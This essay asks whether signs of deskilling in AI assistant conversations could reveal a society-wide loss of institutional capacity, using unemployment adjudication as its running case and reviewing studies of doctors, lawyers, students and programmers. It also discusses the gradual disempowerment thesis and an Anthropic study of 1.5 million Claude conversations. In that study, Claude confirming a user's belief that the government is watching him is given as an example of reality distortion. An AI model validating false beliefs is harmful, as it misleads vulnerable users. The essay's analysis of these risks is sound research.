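# Can Individual Deskilling Signals Indicate a Society-Wide Loss of Institutional Capacity?

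## What does it mean to read a society's capacity from individual skills?

People who hand their work to AI may slowly lose their ability to do it themselves through lack of practice, which is usually called deskilling. AI assistants are unusually well placed to detect this because the delegated work passes through them, and a change in how someone works may show in the conversation. A company that runs an assistant could in principle count such signs across millions of users, but it is much less clear whether the count would be evidence of how well a society's hospitals, agencies, courts, utilities and firms could run without AI.

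In the United States, the states run unemployment insurance, and an adjudicator decides whether each claimant qualifies. The work is hard to learn. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues mention a Californian adjudicator who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. With Colorado's labour department, they built a tool that reads a claim, suggests points to follow up and drafts questions for the claimant and the employer. The adjudicator edits the questions and makes the decision. Ohio's adjudicators use generative AI to navigate a 470-page policy manual, according to StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026), and a human makes the final decision there too.

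Now suppose an agency has its caseworkers draft every decision with an assistant. Two years ago, one caseworker would paste in her own reasoning and ask for help with the wording. Today she pastes in the whole file and asks for the decision, and when the draft misreads the case of a claimant who quit over unsafe staffing, she doesn't correct it. The assistant detects the same change in hundreds of her colleagues, which is some evidence that they have become worse at deciding claims. But the conversations don't show the work of supervisors, auditors, appeal judges, or colleagues who never use the assistant, and they provide even less information about the country as a whole.

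### Skill, delegation and capacity

Delegation means handing a task to AI, whether or not one could still do it oneself. A caseworker who delegates a draft hasn't lost anything by that act alone. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as gradual. Each act of delegation may be sensible, but the skill wears away over many of them. Delegation may therefore be a cause of deskilling as well as a sign of it, and experiments are needed to determine how often it leads to deskilling.

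Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability because AI did the work that would have taught it. People often count this as deskilling. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), for instance, expects the first doctors who work with AI to be less deskilled than the generations after them, though many of those later doctors will have had no skill to lose. The difference matters to anyone monitoring conversations, because never-skilling, unlike deskilling, produces no decline to detect. *AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it discusses, since a learner who once passed an assessment now does worse on it, but this is visible only if someone keeps assessing. Jacob Sherson, who directs a centre for hybrid intelligence at Aarhus University, is more pessimistic in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, where he expects deskilling to become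 visible only in hindsight.

Institutional capacity is an organisation's ability to perform its functions, including repairing and changing how it performs them. This is close to the definition used in development work by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which GSDRC summarises as the ability to perform functions, solve problems, and set and achieve objectives in a sustainable manner. A UNDP practice note on assessment distinguishes three levels of capacity: the individual, the organisation and the "enabling environment" around both. An assessor can start from any of them. This separation suggests that an organisation's capacity cannot simply be inferred from that of individuals.

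Fallback capacity is the part of institutional capacity that remains when AI is unavailable. How much an institution needs depends on how likely the AI is to fail, how long it would be unavailable, and how important and urgent the work is. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* raises these same questions about doctors. An emergency ward and a benefits office will need different amounts. Fallback capacity doesn't return by itself when the AI is removed. *AI Debris* (2026), which looks at what failed AI systems leave behind, warns that an organisation that removes a system may lack skilled staff, tacit knowledge and confidence in human decisions.

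### Four kinds of work without AI

"Running without AI" covers several kinds of work, and an institution can keep one while losing another.

The simplest kind of capacity is the ability to keep routine work going. Some unemployment claims need almost no investigation, such as those following a layoff that the employer doesn't dispute. Caseworkers with rusty skills could probably process these slowly with a manual and a set of templates.

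Exceptions are harder. A claimant who mentions unsafe staffing in passing may have a legal ground for quitting, and someone has to know which further facts would settle it. An agency may have only a few people who are good at this, so it matters a great deal which staff have lost skill, and the office average may be a poor measure of how well the agency can handle such cases.

Institutional capacity also includes the ability to repair or change the procedure itself. Magesh and colleagues recount that in 2013 Michigan deployed a model to identify fraudulent unemployment claims, which led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people. An agency in that position needs people who can work out what the system did and design an alternative. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) uses the term "capacity dissolution" for the loss of this ability, in which decisions are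 still made but the ability to explain, contest or repair them fades. Yao distinguishes this from deskilling because it can happen while specialists still have the relevant skill, if the people who rely on the decisions no longer develop the judgement to question them.

Training new staff is the slowest of the four to go wrong. Many Colorado adjudicators keep their own banks of questions, built up over years, and the researchers found that writing good questions was hard to learn. They hoped their tool would make newcomers productive sooner. It might, but it might also take away the practice that made the older adjudicators good, and the agency would find out only when those adjudicators retired.

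*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) defines organisational capability in much the same way, including diagnosing novel failures, adapting under pressure and training successors as well as finishing tasks. An assistant provides lopsided evidence of these abilities, because most of what a caseworker types into it presumably concerns routine drafting. Any sign of weakening skill would therefore mostly concern the work that is easiest to restore.

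### From a conversation to a country

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures in place of another that is harder to observe. Institutions have always used them. Yao points out that a case note used to stand for professional judgement, and that AI loosens the connection, because the note now arrives whether or not anyone exercised the judgement. A deskilling signal, meaning something observable in a person's use of AI that an observer takes as evidence of deskilling, would be a new proxy, and for something a good deal larger than one person's judgement. Getting from it to society takes three inferences:

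1. From signal to personal skill. The caseworker's conversations have changed because she has become worse at deciding claims.
2. From personal skill to institution. Because she and her colleagues have become worse, the agency can do less without AI.
3. From institution to society. Because this agency and others like it can do less, the country can do less.

Any one of these can fail while the other two are sound. For example, the Colorado tool recorded how much adjudicators changed the AI's drafts. A falling number of edits would be an obvious candidate for a deskilling signal, but the number would also fall if the drafts got better or a manager told everyone to work faster. Edits could therefore fall without caseworkers losing any skill, even if such a loss would put the agency and the country in trouble.

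An agency may also remain capable even if its caseworkers have lost the skill to decide claims by hand. It might keep a small team that still does this and could train the rest. In Colorado's system, quality teams audit a random sample of decisions each quarter, and claimants and employers can appeal to an administrative law judge, so a weak caseworker's decision is not necessarily final. These checks are less reassuring if they also depend on AI. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes a plan in Nevada for a Google system to read transcripts of appeal hearings and recommend decisions to human referees. If caseworkers and referees both rely on AI, an outage would disrupt both the initial decisions and the appeals meant to check them.

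Judging an institution's capacity from individual skills can also miss a real loss. An agency that stops hiring juniors may lose its future adjudicators while every current one remains as skilled as ever, and no conversation would show a decline.

The last step is from a single agency to the whole country. One state's agency might be unable to function without AI, but the country would lose little if other states' agencies could lend it staff, or if the government could pay everyone a flat sum until the system came back. If every state had bought the same system and let the same skills go, no state would have skilled staff to lend.

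Someone who is 80 percent sure of each inference in this chain, given the ones before it, should put only about 51 percent on all three holding (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even if one of them fails, a society may still be losing capacity, because institutions also fail for other reasons. Zeichner, Perez and colleagues, writing for the US Department of Labor, report that initial unemployment claims jumped by 3,000 percent within weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, from 220,000 a week, when the states' staffing was at its lowest in decades. The share of payments that went out on time fell from 90 to 52 percent, according to Magesh and colleagues. A deskilling signal would not have detected this failure, because it could happen without anyone losing skills.

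### Where the question comes from

Much of the current interest goes back to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human labour and thought, so a state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably willing. The paper argues that as AI replaces that labour, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI seizes power or malfunctions. Losses in one system then spread to the others, for example when firms that have replaced their workers use the profits to shape policy. Eventually, humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

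This argument is about displaced participation rather than lost skill. An agency may replace an adjudicator who is as able as ever, while one who has forgotten how to judge a claim may keep her job and sign every decision. The two concerns overlap in the second case, because a person who can't tell a good draft from a bad one has influence only on paper. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure disempowerment, such as tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These would show who or what is doing the work and whether people can follow it, but not what people could still do without AI.

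Later writers have tried to build the argument up from people and firms. In Rohde's five-step account, AI produces plausible output, and managers conclude that it has replaced the underlying capability. They then hire less and depend more on outside platforms. Hidden losses build up as tacit knowledge and apprenticeships disappear, and many such firms together make the economy more fragile. The account is believable, but Rohde presents it as a conceptual synthesis. Its best evidence comes from software development, and Rohde extends it to other professions by analogy.

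*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutional capacity and human skill as decaying at separate rates, 8 and 9 percent a year respectively. Keeping them separate seems right, but the values are borrowed from research on organisational learning and skill atrophy that fits them only loosely. The paper supports its 9 percent a year partly with a finding of 10 to 20 percent a month. Even 10 percent a month compounds to a loss of about 72 percent a year, far outside the 2 to 15 percent that the paper tests. The rates also don't show how much institutional capacity declines with a given loss of skill.

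### People or structure

Two intuitions pull against each other here, and both have a good deal going for them.

One argument is that institutions consist of people, so widespread loss of skill must matter. An essay in Social Europe makes a strong version of this argument, describing a ministry or a court as accumulated human judgement that takes decades of apprenticeship to build and can disappear in a single budget cycle. The usual performance figures won't reveal the loss, because they track output, which AI maintains. The first posts to go are junior ones, where people would have learned to judge. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, go further and call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", partly because they erode expertise. That thesis is disputed, and Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reports a published response by Andrew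 Perlman.

The opposing intuition is that institutions exist so that nothing depends on one person's skill. Oddly, Hartzog and Silbey supply much of the case for it. They describe institutions as working through assigned roles, a hierarchy of authority and routines that pass knowledge from one generation to the next. They use "institution" for the shared norms of a field such as medicine and call the hospital an organisation, but a hospital has these roles and routines too. They are why a benefits office can keep paying people even though its staff forget things, quit and die. A UNDP primer on development advises against stand-alone training and recommends tying new skills to the organisation's needs and to incentives for using them. If training individuals doesn't by itself improve an organisation, then a loss of individual skill needn't harm it by the same amount, although it surely would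 once skill fell below some level.

The two differ mostly in how the losses arrive. Roles and routines protect an institution well when people leave one at a time, because those who remain can still do the work and teach it. They offer much less protection when everyone in the role loses the same ability together. The worry about people losing skills is weak wherever an institution needs only a few experts and still has them. It would therefore help to know how many people must have a skill for the agency to function and how many still have it, but the assistant in the caseworkers' conversations has neither number.

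Social Europe proposes regularly testing what staff can do without the system and tracking the gap between their assisted and unassisted work as a "dependency index". The Colorado trial already made one such comparison, and adjudicators without the AI handled real historical claims as well and as fast as those who had it. But the trial covered a single task in a test environment, and the adjudicators were new to the tool. It would be more informative to take the AI away from adjudicators who had worked with it for several years.

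## Does using AI weaken people's own skills?

A proper test of whether AI makes adjudicators worse at their job would take several years. Researchers would test a group without AI, give AI to a random half, and test everyone without it again at the end. They would need the first test to distinguish people who lost a skill (deskilling) from people who never had it (never-skilling). Because skills and caseloads change anyway, they would also need the half without AI for comparison. Existing studies tend to lack at least one of these parts, and the missing parts largely determine whether a study can detect deskilling, never-skilling or neither.

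### People who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, a type of precancerous growth. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the doctors worked in Poland and had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They then got an AI system that flags adenomas in real time, but only on some days. In the three months before it arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it, a fall of about a fifth.

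These doctors already had the skill, so the lower rate can't be a failure to learn. But the study was observational and compared two periods, with no group of doctors who went without AI throughout. Other changes between the periods, such as in the mix of patients or the workload, could also have lowered the rate.

It's also unclear whether the doctors lost an ability or just stopped looking as hard. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without it. The doctors also kept doing colonoscopies without AI on some days, so lack of practice seems a poor explanation for such a fast drop. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but the difference matters to the hospital because inattention might correct itself within days of losing the AI, while a doctor who can no longer recognise an adenoma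 needs retraining.

In 2018, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team described a clearer case of forgetting. A group of accountants had used an automated accounting system, which wasn't AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American. This looks like deskilling in the strict sense, but it is only one group, and the case doesn't show how many years the forgetting took.

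A randomised trial suggests that using AI can strengthen some professionals' own skills. The economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months, according to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. Some lawyers had a custom AI tool and the others worked as usual. Attorneys who didn't know which lawyers had the tool scored the work. Drafts written with AI were better by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. The lawyers later reviewed a patent application without AI. Among those with at least seven years' experience, lawyers who had used the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better than those who hadn't, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026).

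Three months of using AI apparently made senior lawyers better at working without it. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), describes a tool that critiques patent claims as well as drafting them, so the lawyers may have learned to spot flaws by reading months of criticism of their own claims.

Dropout may have biased the trial's comparison, since only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the full protocol and those who struggled may have been more likely to leave one group than the other. Google funded the work, the firms had patent-drafting relationships with Google, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. The trial's registered aim was to measure how fast and how far people acquire skill. Three months is probably too short for a lawyer with seven years of experience to forget much, so the trial is better evidence that AI can teach experts than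 that it can't deskill them.

### People who were still learning

The evidence of harm is stronger for learners, and it comes from experiments. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, randomly assigned nearly 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics as usual, with a chatbot that would simply give answers, or with an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problem. Tsipursky (2026) summarises the results in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the chatbot than without AI, and 127 percent higher with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent worse than the students who had practised as usual. The tutor group did no worse than those students, but any improvement was not statistically significant.

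The tutor removed the harm, but its large gain in practice scores did not carry over to the exam. The chatbot group scored higher than the students without AI in practice and lower on the exam, so practice scores alone would have been misleading. The 17 percent figure compares the chatbot group with classmates who practised without AI rather than with its own earlier scores. It therefore means that the group learned less from practice, not that it forgot any mathematics.

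Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found much the same among working programmers. They ran the trial at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, with 52 people who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library that lets a program do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower. (The paper reports this as 17 percent, but it is about 15.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

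The group averages were 0.74 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77 percent of the people with it. That is a large effect, but the estimate is imprecise because the trial had only 52 people. Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, gave a d of 1.7, and they planned the main trial assuming the real effect was half as large.

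The recordings suggest that the groups differed because participants without AI ran into more errors. Their median was three, compared with one for participants with AI, and some of the common errors could be fixed only by understanding how Trio works. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding faults in code, although Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison. This matters for institutions because people who supervise an AI have to find faults in its work.

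Nobody in this trial had used Trio before, so it shows never-skilling, which is failing to learn a skill in the first place, rather than deskilling. News coverage often treats it as evidence of deskilling. Scientific American, for instance, puts it beside the Polish doctors under a headline about ruined skills. If a company's developers all learned with AI in this way, they could hand in working code for years without being able to fix it.

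In the patent trial, junior lawyers who had the tool showed no average gain on the later task without AI, but they had more good results and more poor ones than juniors who didn't have it. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

### Giving up sooner

Some experiments test how people perform just after losing AI help, rather than whether they forget skills or fail to learn them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people in the United States online for three short randomised experiments. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the correct solutions. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve. Participants who'd had AI solved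 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. There was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as giving up.

The researchers acknowledge a flaw in that experiment. They dropped people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so weak participants who would have been removed from the first group stayed in the second. The second experiment screened everyone beforehand with problems they had to solve without AI. The gap shrank to 71 percent for people who'd had AI against 77 percent for those who hadn't, the effect size (d) fell from 0.45 to 0.20, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension,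 the gap was 76 percent against 89, and people who'd had AI skipped more often, 8 percent against 1.

Adults who learned fractions at school can't have forgotten them in ten minutes. The people without AI may have done better because they had warmed up on a dozen problems. Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels like more effort than before. Either effect might be gone by the next morning. The researchers tested people minutes after removing the AI, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or builds up with daily use.

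The setting may also exaggerate the effect. Participants received a flat fee and knew that mistakes had no consequences, whereas an adjudicator has a claimant waiting for money. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use AI, but some may have used it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, which also recruited people online, 35 percent and then about 25 percent of those told not to use AI still used it. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens.

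Liu and colleagues present their results as cognitive evidence for the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but a quarter of an hour of work on fractions is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The results do suggest that staff may work worse in the first minutes after an AI fails, even if they have lost no skill. This is a more modest concern, but one an agency should care about.

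### What people do with the AI

How people use AI seems to explain much of the variation in these results. In the second fraction experiment, 61 percent of people with AI reported using it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI, and skipped 5 percent. Shen and Tamkin found a similar split. The four people who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent. Two people who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood it averaged 86 percent.

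Liu and colleagues' data are weak evidence that asking for hints protects people, because participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89 percent of the final problems, while the control group, which also worked alone, solved 77 percent. The people in the two groups presumably differed, even though their scores on the three easy screening problems were similar. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less interested from the start. Bastani and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because it randomly assigned students to a chatbot or a tutor.

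In a trial with about 100 law students, those who used AI on one task did better on the next task, which they did without it. Nick Bednar, Daniel Schwarcz and two fellow professors at the University of Minnesota published the trial in April 2026, according to Midwest Frontier AI, and they describe it in National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*. The students first synthesised a set of legal sources, some with AI and some without, and then all applied those sources to a client's problem without AI. The researchers had expected the AI group to do worse on the second task. But AI had improved the students' syntheses by roughly 50 to 70 percent, and the second task built on the first. The researchers' explanation is that good early work improved what came after, so the trial doesn't show that the students would reason better about the next client. When everyone later used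 AI to revise, students who had written strong memos often made them worse.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Song Yao, 2026) covers the longest period of these studies, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe who used AI, so the study inferred it from signs in practice records: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries to fix errors. After ChatGPT's release, most users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6 percent of the average gain. This is slower learning rather than a loss of skill, and the effect is small compared with those in the experiments.

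The link with slower improvement was smaller and not statistically significant among people who had reached one of two elite contests that ban AI and supervise their finals in person. Among contestants at the university-level contest who had started in the AI era, those who shifted more towards the signs of AI use were on teams that scored somewhat higher, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). Song Yao suggests that qualifying rounds eliminate people who use AI instead of practising but let through those who use it to practise.

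That may be right, but programmers who are simply getting better also solve problems at the first attempt. The link with team scores was weaker among people who had started before AI, which counts somewhat against improvement as the explanation, since improvement would have produced the same pattern then. Codeforces also doesn't supervise its own contests, so its ratings may partly reflect help from AI.

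### What people report about themselves

Surveys are weaker evidence, though they're cheap and can reach many more people. In a 2026 survey of US health workers cited by Scientific American, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. This measures worry rather than skill, and a doctor can worry after reading about the Polish colonoscopies even if her own skills haven't declined. The survey also can't detect a loss that people haven't noticed.

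Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. Daily AI use rose from 52 to 96 percent, but the groups were small (21, 36 and 23 people) and their members changed between rounds, so some of the rise may come from who answered. On four mathematics problems included in the study, accuracy fell from 95 percent on the easiest to 48 percent on the hardest. This is a difference between easy and hard problems rather than a change over time, so it isn't evidence of deskilling. Participants could also use ChatGPT, so the scores don't measure what they could do alone.

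The study is more useful for judging how far to trust self-reports. On the hardest problem, participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. People who misjudge an answer they have just given by that much are unlikely to notice their own ability changing slowly over years. Self-reports can still be informative, however. In the Trio trial, the people without AI said they had learned more, and they also scored higher on the quiz.

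### How far the first inference can go

The case that AI use weakens personal skill is strongest for people who are learning something new and let the AI produce the answers. In randomised experiments, school students and programmers who did this learned less than they would have otherwise. The experiments covered only practice sessions for the students and a single hour for the programmers, but the effect can matter without years of AI use, because someone who never learns a skill has no earlier level to return to.

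The evidence on experienced people is thinner and contradictory. The doctors got worse over a few months, while the senior patent lawyers got better. The difference between their tasks may explain this. Spotting an adenoma takes steady attention to a screen, while reviewing a patent application takes reasoning, which the tool's criticisms could have helped the lawyers practice. No study here tests that guess. A caseworker's job takes some attention and some reasoning, so neither result easily applies to it. Using AI at work also doesn't always leave people dependent on it. Customer-support agents who had used an assistant kept some of their extra speed when it went down.

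Almost nothing is known about people who have used current AI systems for years. The Trio trial used GPT-4o in a chat window, where people at least had to decide what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks with little human involvement, though their trial didn't test this. Their expectation seems plausible because people would no longer have to think even about what to ask.

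*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that current methods can't show whether AI erodes skill formation across a whole population. Usage records cover many people but don't show what they can do without AI, while experiments test this only in narrow groups. The paper proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests of their ability, and varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

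Until someone does this, the same behaviour should count differently for new and experienced staff. If a new caseworker has asked the assistant for every decision since her first week, it's reasonable to suspect that she hasn't learned to decide claims. If a colleague with 17 years' experience starts doing the same, she is getting less practice, but the evidence doesn't show how much skill she will lose, or how soon.

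## Can an assistant's conversations show that a user has lost a skill?

Suppose a caseworker with 17 years' experience has become worse at deciding claims. Her conversations with her assistant show what she asks for, what she pastes in, which changes she requests and which mistakes she lets through. If the assistant keeps old conversations, it can compare this year's with last year's. Few managers have such a detailed record of how someone works.

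But the record covers only the chat. She may rewrite a draft in the agency's own software, phone the employer, or decide the next three claims without AI. A colleague may catch the mistake she let through. Because she had help available in the conversations, they also don't show whether she could decide a claim without it.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which much of the useful evidence lay outside the chat. The researchers gave 77 people three tasks and a chatbot set up to make plausible mistakes, then scored how far the mistakes affected people's answers. When planning a trip, people who relied too heavily on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unchanged. More careful people pasted one to three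 times and sometimes revised the result. When summarising an article, careful people tended to read the task closely first. A browser extension captured this behaviour by logging clicks, scrolling and keystrokes on both the chat page and the task page. An assistant on its own would miss the reading and most of the editing.

The experiment also measured overreliance, which means accepting incorrect AI output. Someone can do that in a momentary lapse without having lost any skill. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes such single failures of judgement from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting AI replace one's own judgement and learning. Overdependence seems more likely to lead to deskilling, but one conversation can't show a lasting habit.

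### Signs and their innocent explanations

Several changes in the caseworker's conversations could serve as deskilling signals. Each of them also has an explanation in which she has lost nothing.

| Candidate signal | What it might mean | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for the whole decision, not help with the wording | She can no longer work it out | She has a backlog, or sensibly delegates routine claims |
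| She corrects fewer drafts | She no longer notices what is wrong | The drafts have improved, or she edits them elsewhere |
| She accepts an error | She doesn't recognise it | She is in a hurry, or expects a colleague to check |
| She asks basic questions about her field | She has forgotten the basics | She has a new job, or is writing a guide for beginners |
| She asks the same question every week | She no longer remembers the answer | Asking is quicker than memorising |
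| She includes less of her own reasoning | She has less to include | She has found that the assistant does well without it |
| She says she couldn't manage without the assistant | It's true | She is being polite, or her workload now assumes AI |

Some of these explanations are easy to check. If everyone makes fewer corrections in the week a provider releases a better model, the new model is the most likely cause. Others depend on facts the assistant doesn't have, such as whether the office is short of staff.

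Combining the signals and trusting them when several agree helps less than it seems to, because one innocent cause can produce many of them. A caseworker with a deadline will ask for whole decisions, leave out her reasoning, correct the assistant less and miss more errors. Waiting to see whether the pattern persists is better. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of emotional reliance in 114 conversations with AI companions, recommends responding to recurring and compounding patterns instead of isolated signals. Waiting would rule out a brief deadline, but a new job or a better model can permanently change someone's conversations without any loss of skill.

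### Estimating skill from text

An assistant could also try to estimate directly how much a person knows. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) tested seven language models on 27,188 messages from a company's Slack workspace and compared their estimates with self-ratings from 27 of the workspace's users. The best model was off by an average of 21 points on a 100-point scale. Guessing 50 for everyone would be off by an average of 25 if the self-ratings were spread evenly across the scale. Having more messages from a person barely improved the estimates. Self-ratings are unreliable, so the models may have done better or worse than this suggests. Still, an error of that size could easily hide a gradual loss of skill.

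Part of the problem seems to be that advanced vocabulary can hide a lack of skill. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes a chemistry user whom one method rated too highly because the questions contained advanced terms. It attributes the error to judging users by the topics they ask about rather than by what they understand. The paper's own method, which uses probing questions such as what the user's first step would be in a short example, placed the same user correctly. A caseworker who has lost her judgement will probably keep her vocabulary for years, so an assistant that judges her by her vocabulary would notice the loss late or not at all.

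Assistants may also tend to overestimate what users know. In *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), which covers 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, the replies were pitched above the expertise the user had shown in 57 percent of conversations and below it in only 4 percent. *RecQuest* (2025) tests ways of estimating what people know from their conversations with a recommender system. One method updates its estimate after every message but can only raise it or leave it unchanged. This is a reasonable way to keep the estimate stable within a conversation, but it cannot detect deskilling.

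### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to find a related kind of harm in real conversations. It analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated three kinds:

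- Reality distortion potential, for example when Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is watching him.
- Value judgement distortion potential, for example when a user lets Claude decide whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential, for example when a user has Claude script her messages to a partner and seems to send them unchanged.

They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance or dependency, and personal vulnerability.

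A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left about 7 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these on all seven scales, from none to severe. A privacy tool called Clio gave the researchers counts and summaries instead of the conversations themselves, and they couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Severe reliance or dependency appeared in about 1 in 2,500. Mild potential for each of the three distortions was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of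 those on software development, which made up around 40 percent of use.

To check the classifier, a person rated 50 conversations on the seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would do so for all but severe cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening step wrongly removed about 12 percent of those rated moderate or severe on any scale.

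This check is too small to confirm the severe rates. The rate for reality distortion amounts to roughly 1,140 conversations, or 1 percent of those that passed the screening. Opus could have produced all of these cases by wrongly rating 1 percent of the conversations that passed as severe, and a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate that low. Many of the cases are presumably real, since the summaries describe convincing examples. Sharma and colleagues say that their method doesn't provide high-precision estimates.

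To look for a trend, they also used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over months rather than all at once. Risky topics became more common, but this explains at most part of the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics.

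Anthropic says it "can't pinpoint why" the rise occurred. Different people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, making disempowering conversations a larger share of the sample. The same explanations would apply to a deskilling signal tracked over the same year.

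### Disempowerment isn't deskilling

The study doesn't measure skill, and Sharma and colleagues say that deskilling need not disempower anyone. Their example is a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. She can still see the world accurately and act on her values. People can also be disempowered without losing a skill. Someone short of time may let an AI write her public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment may misstate her view.

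The classifier's instructions also exclude much of what would interest someone studying skills. When rating action distortion, the classifier must not consider whether the user ought to be developing the skill herself. It doesn't count coursework unless the subject involves values, or ordinary work documents if the user decides what goes into them. A programmer who could no longer write code without Claude might be rated "none" on every scale if she never mentioned that she couldn't.

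The reliance scale comes closest to detecting deskilling. Its instructions direct the classifier to consider what happens when the AI is unavailable, and one of its signs of mild reliance is difficulty or discomfort with tasks that the user used to manage alone. But the published rates cover the whole scale, which also includes habits such as always asking the AI first. The evidence also depends on what users happen to say about themselves, and people are poor judges of slow changes in their own ability.

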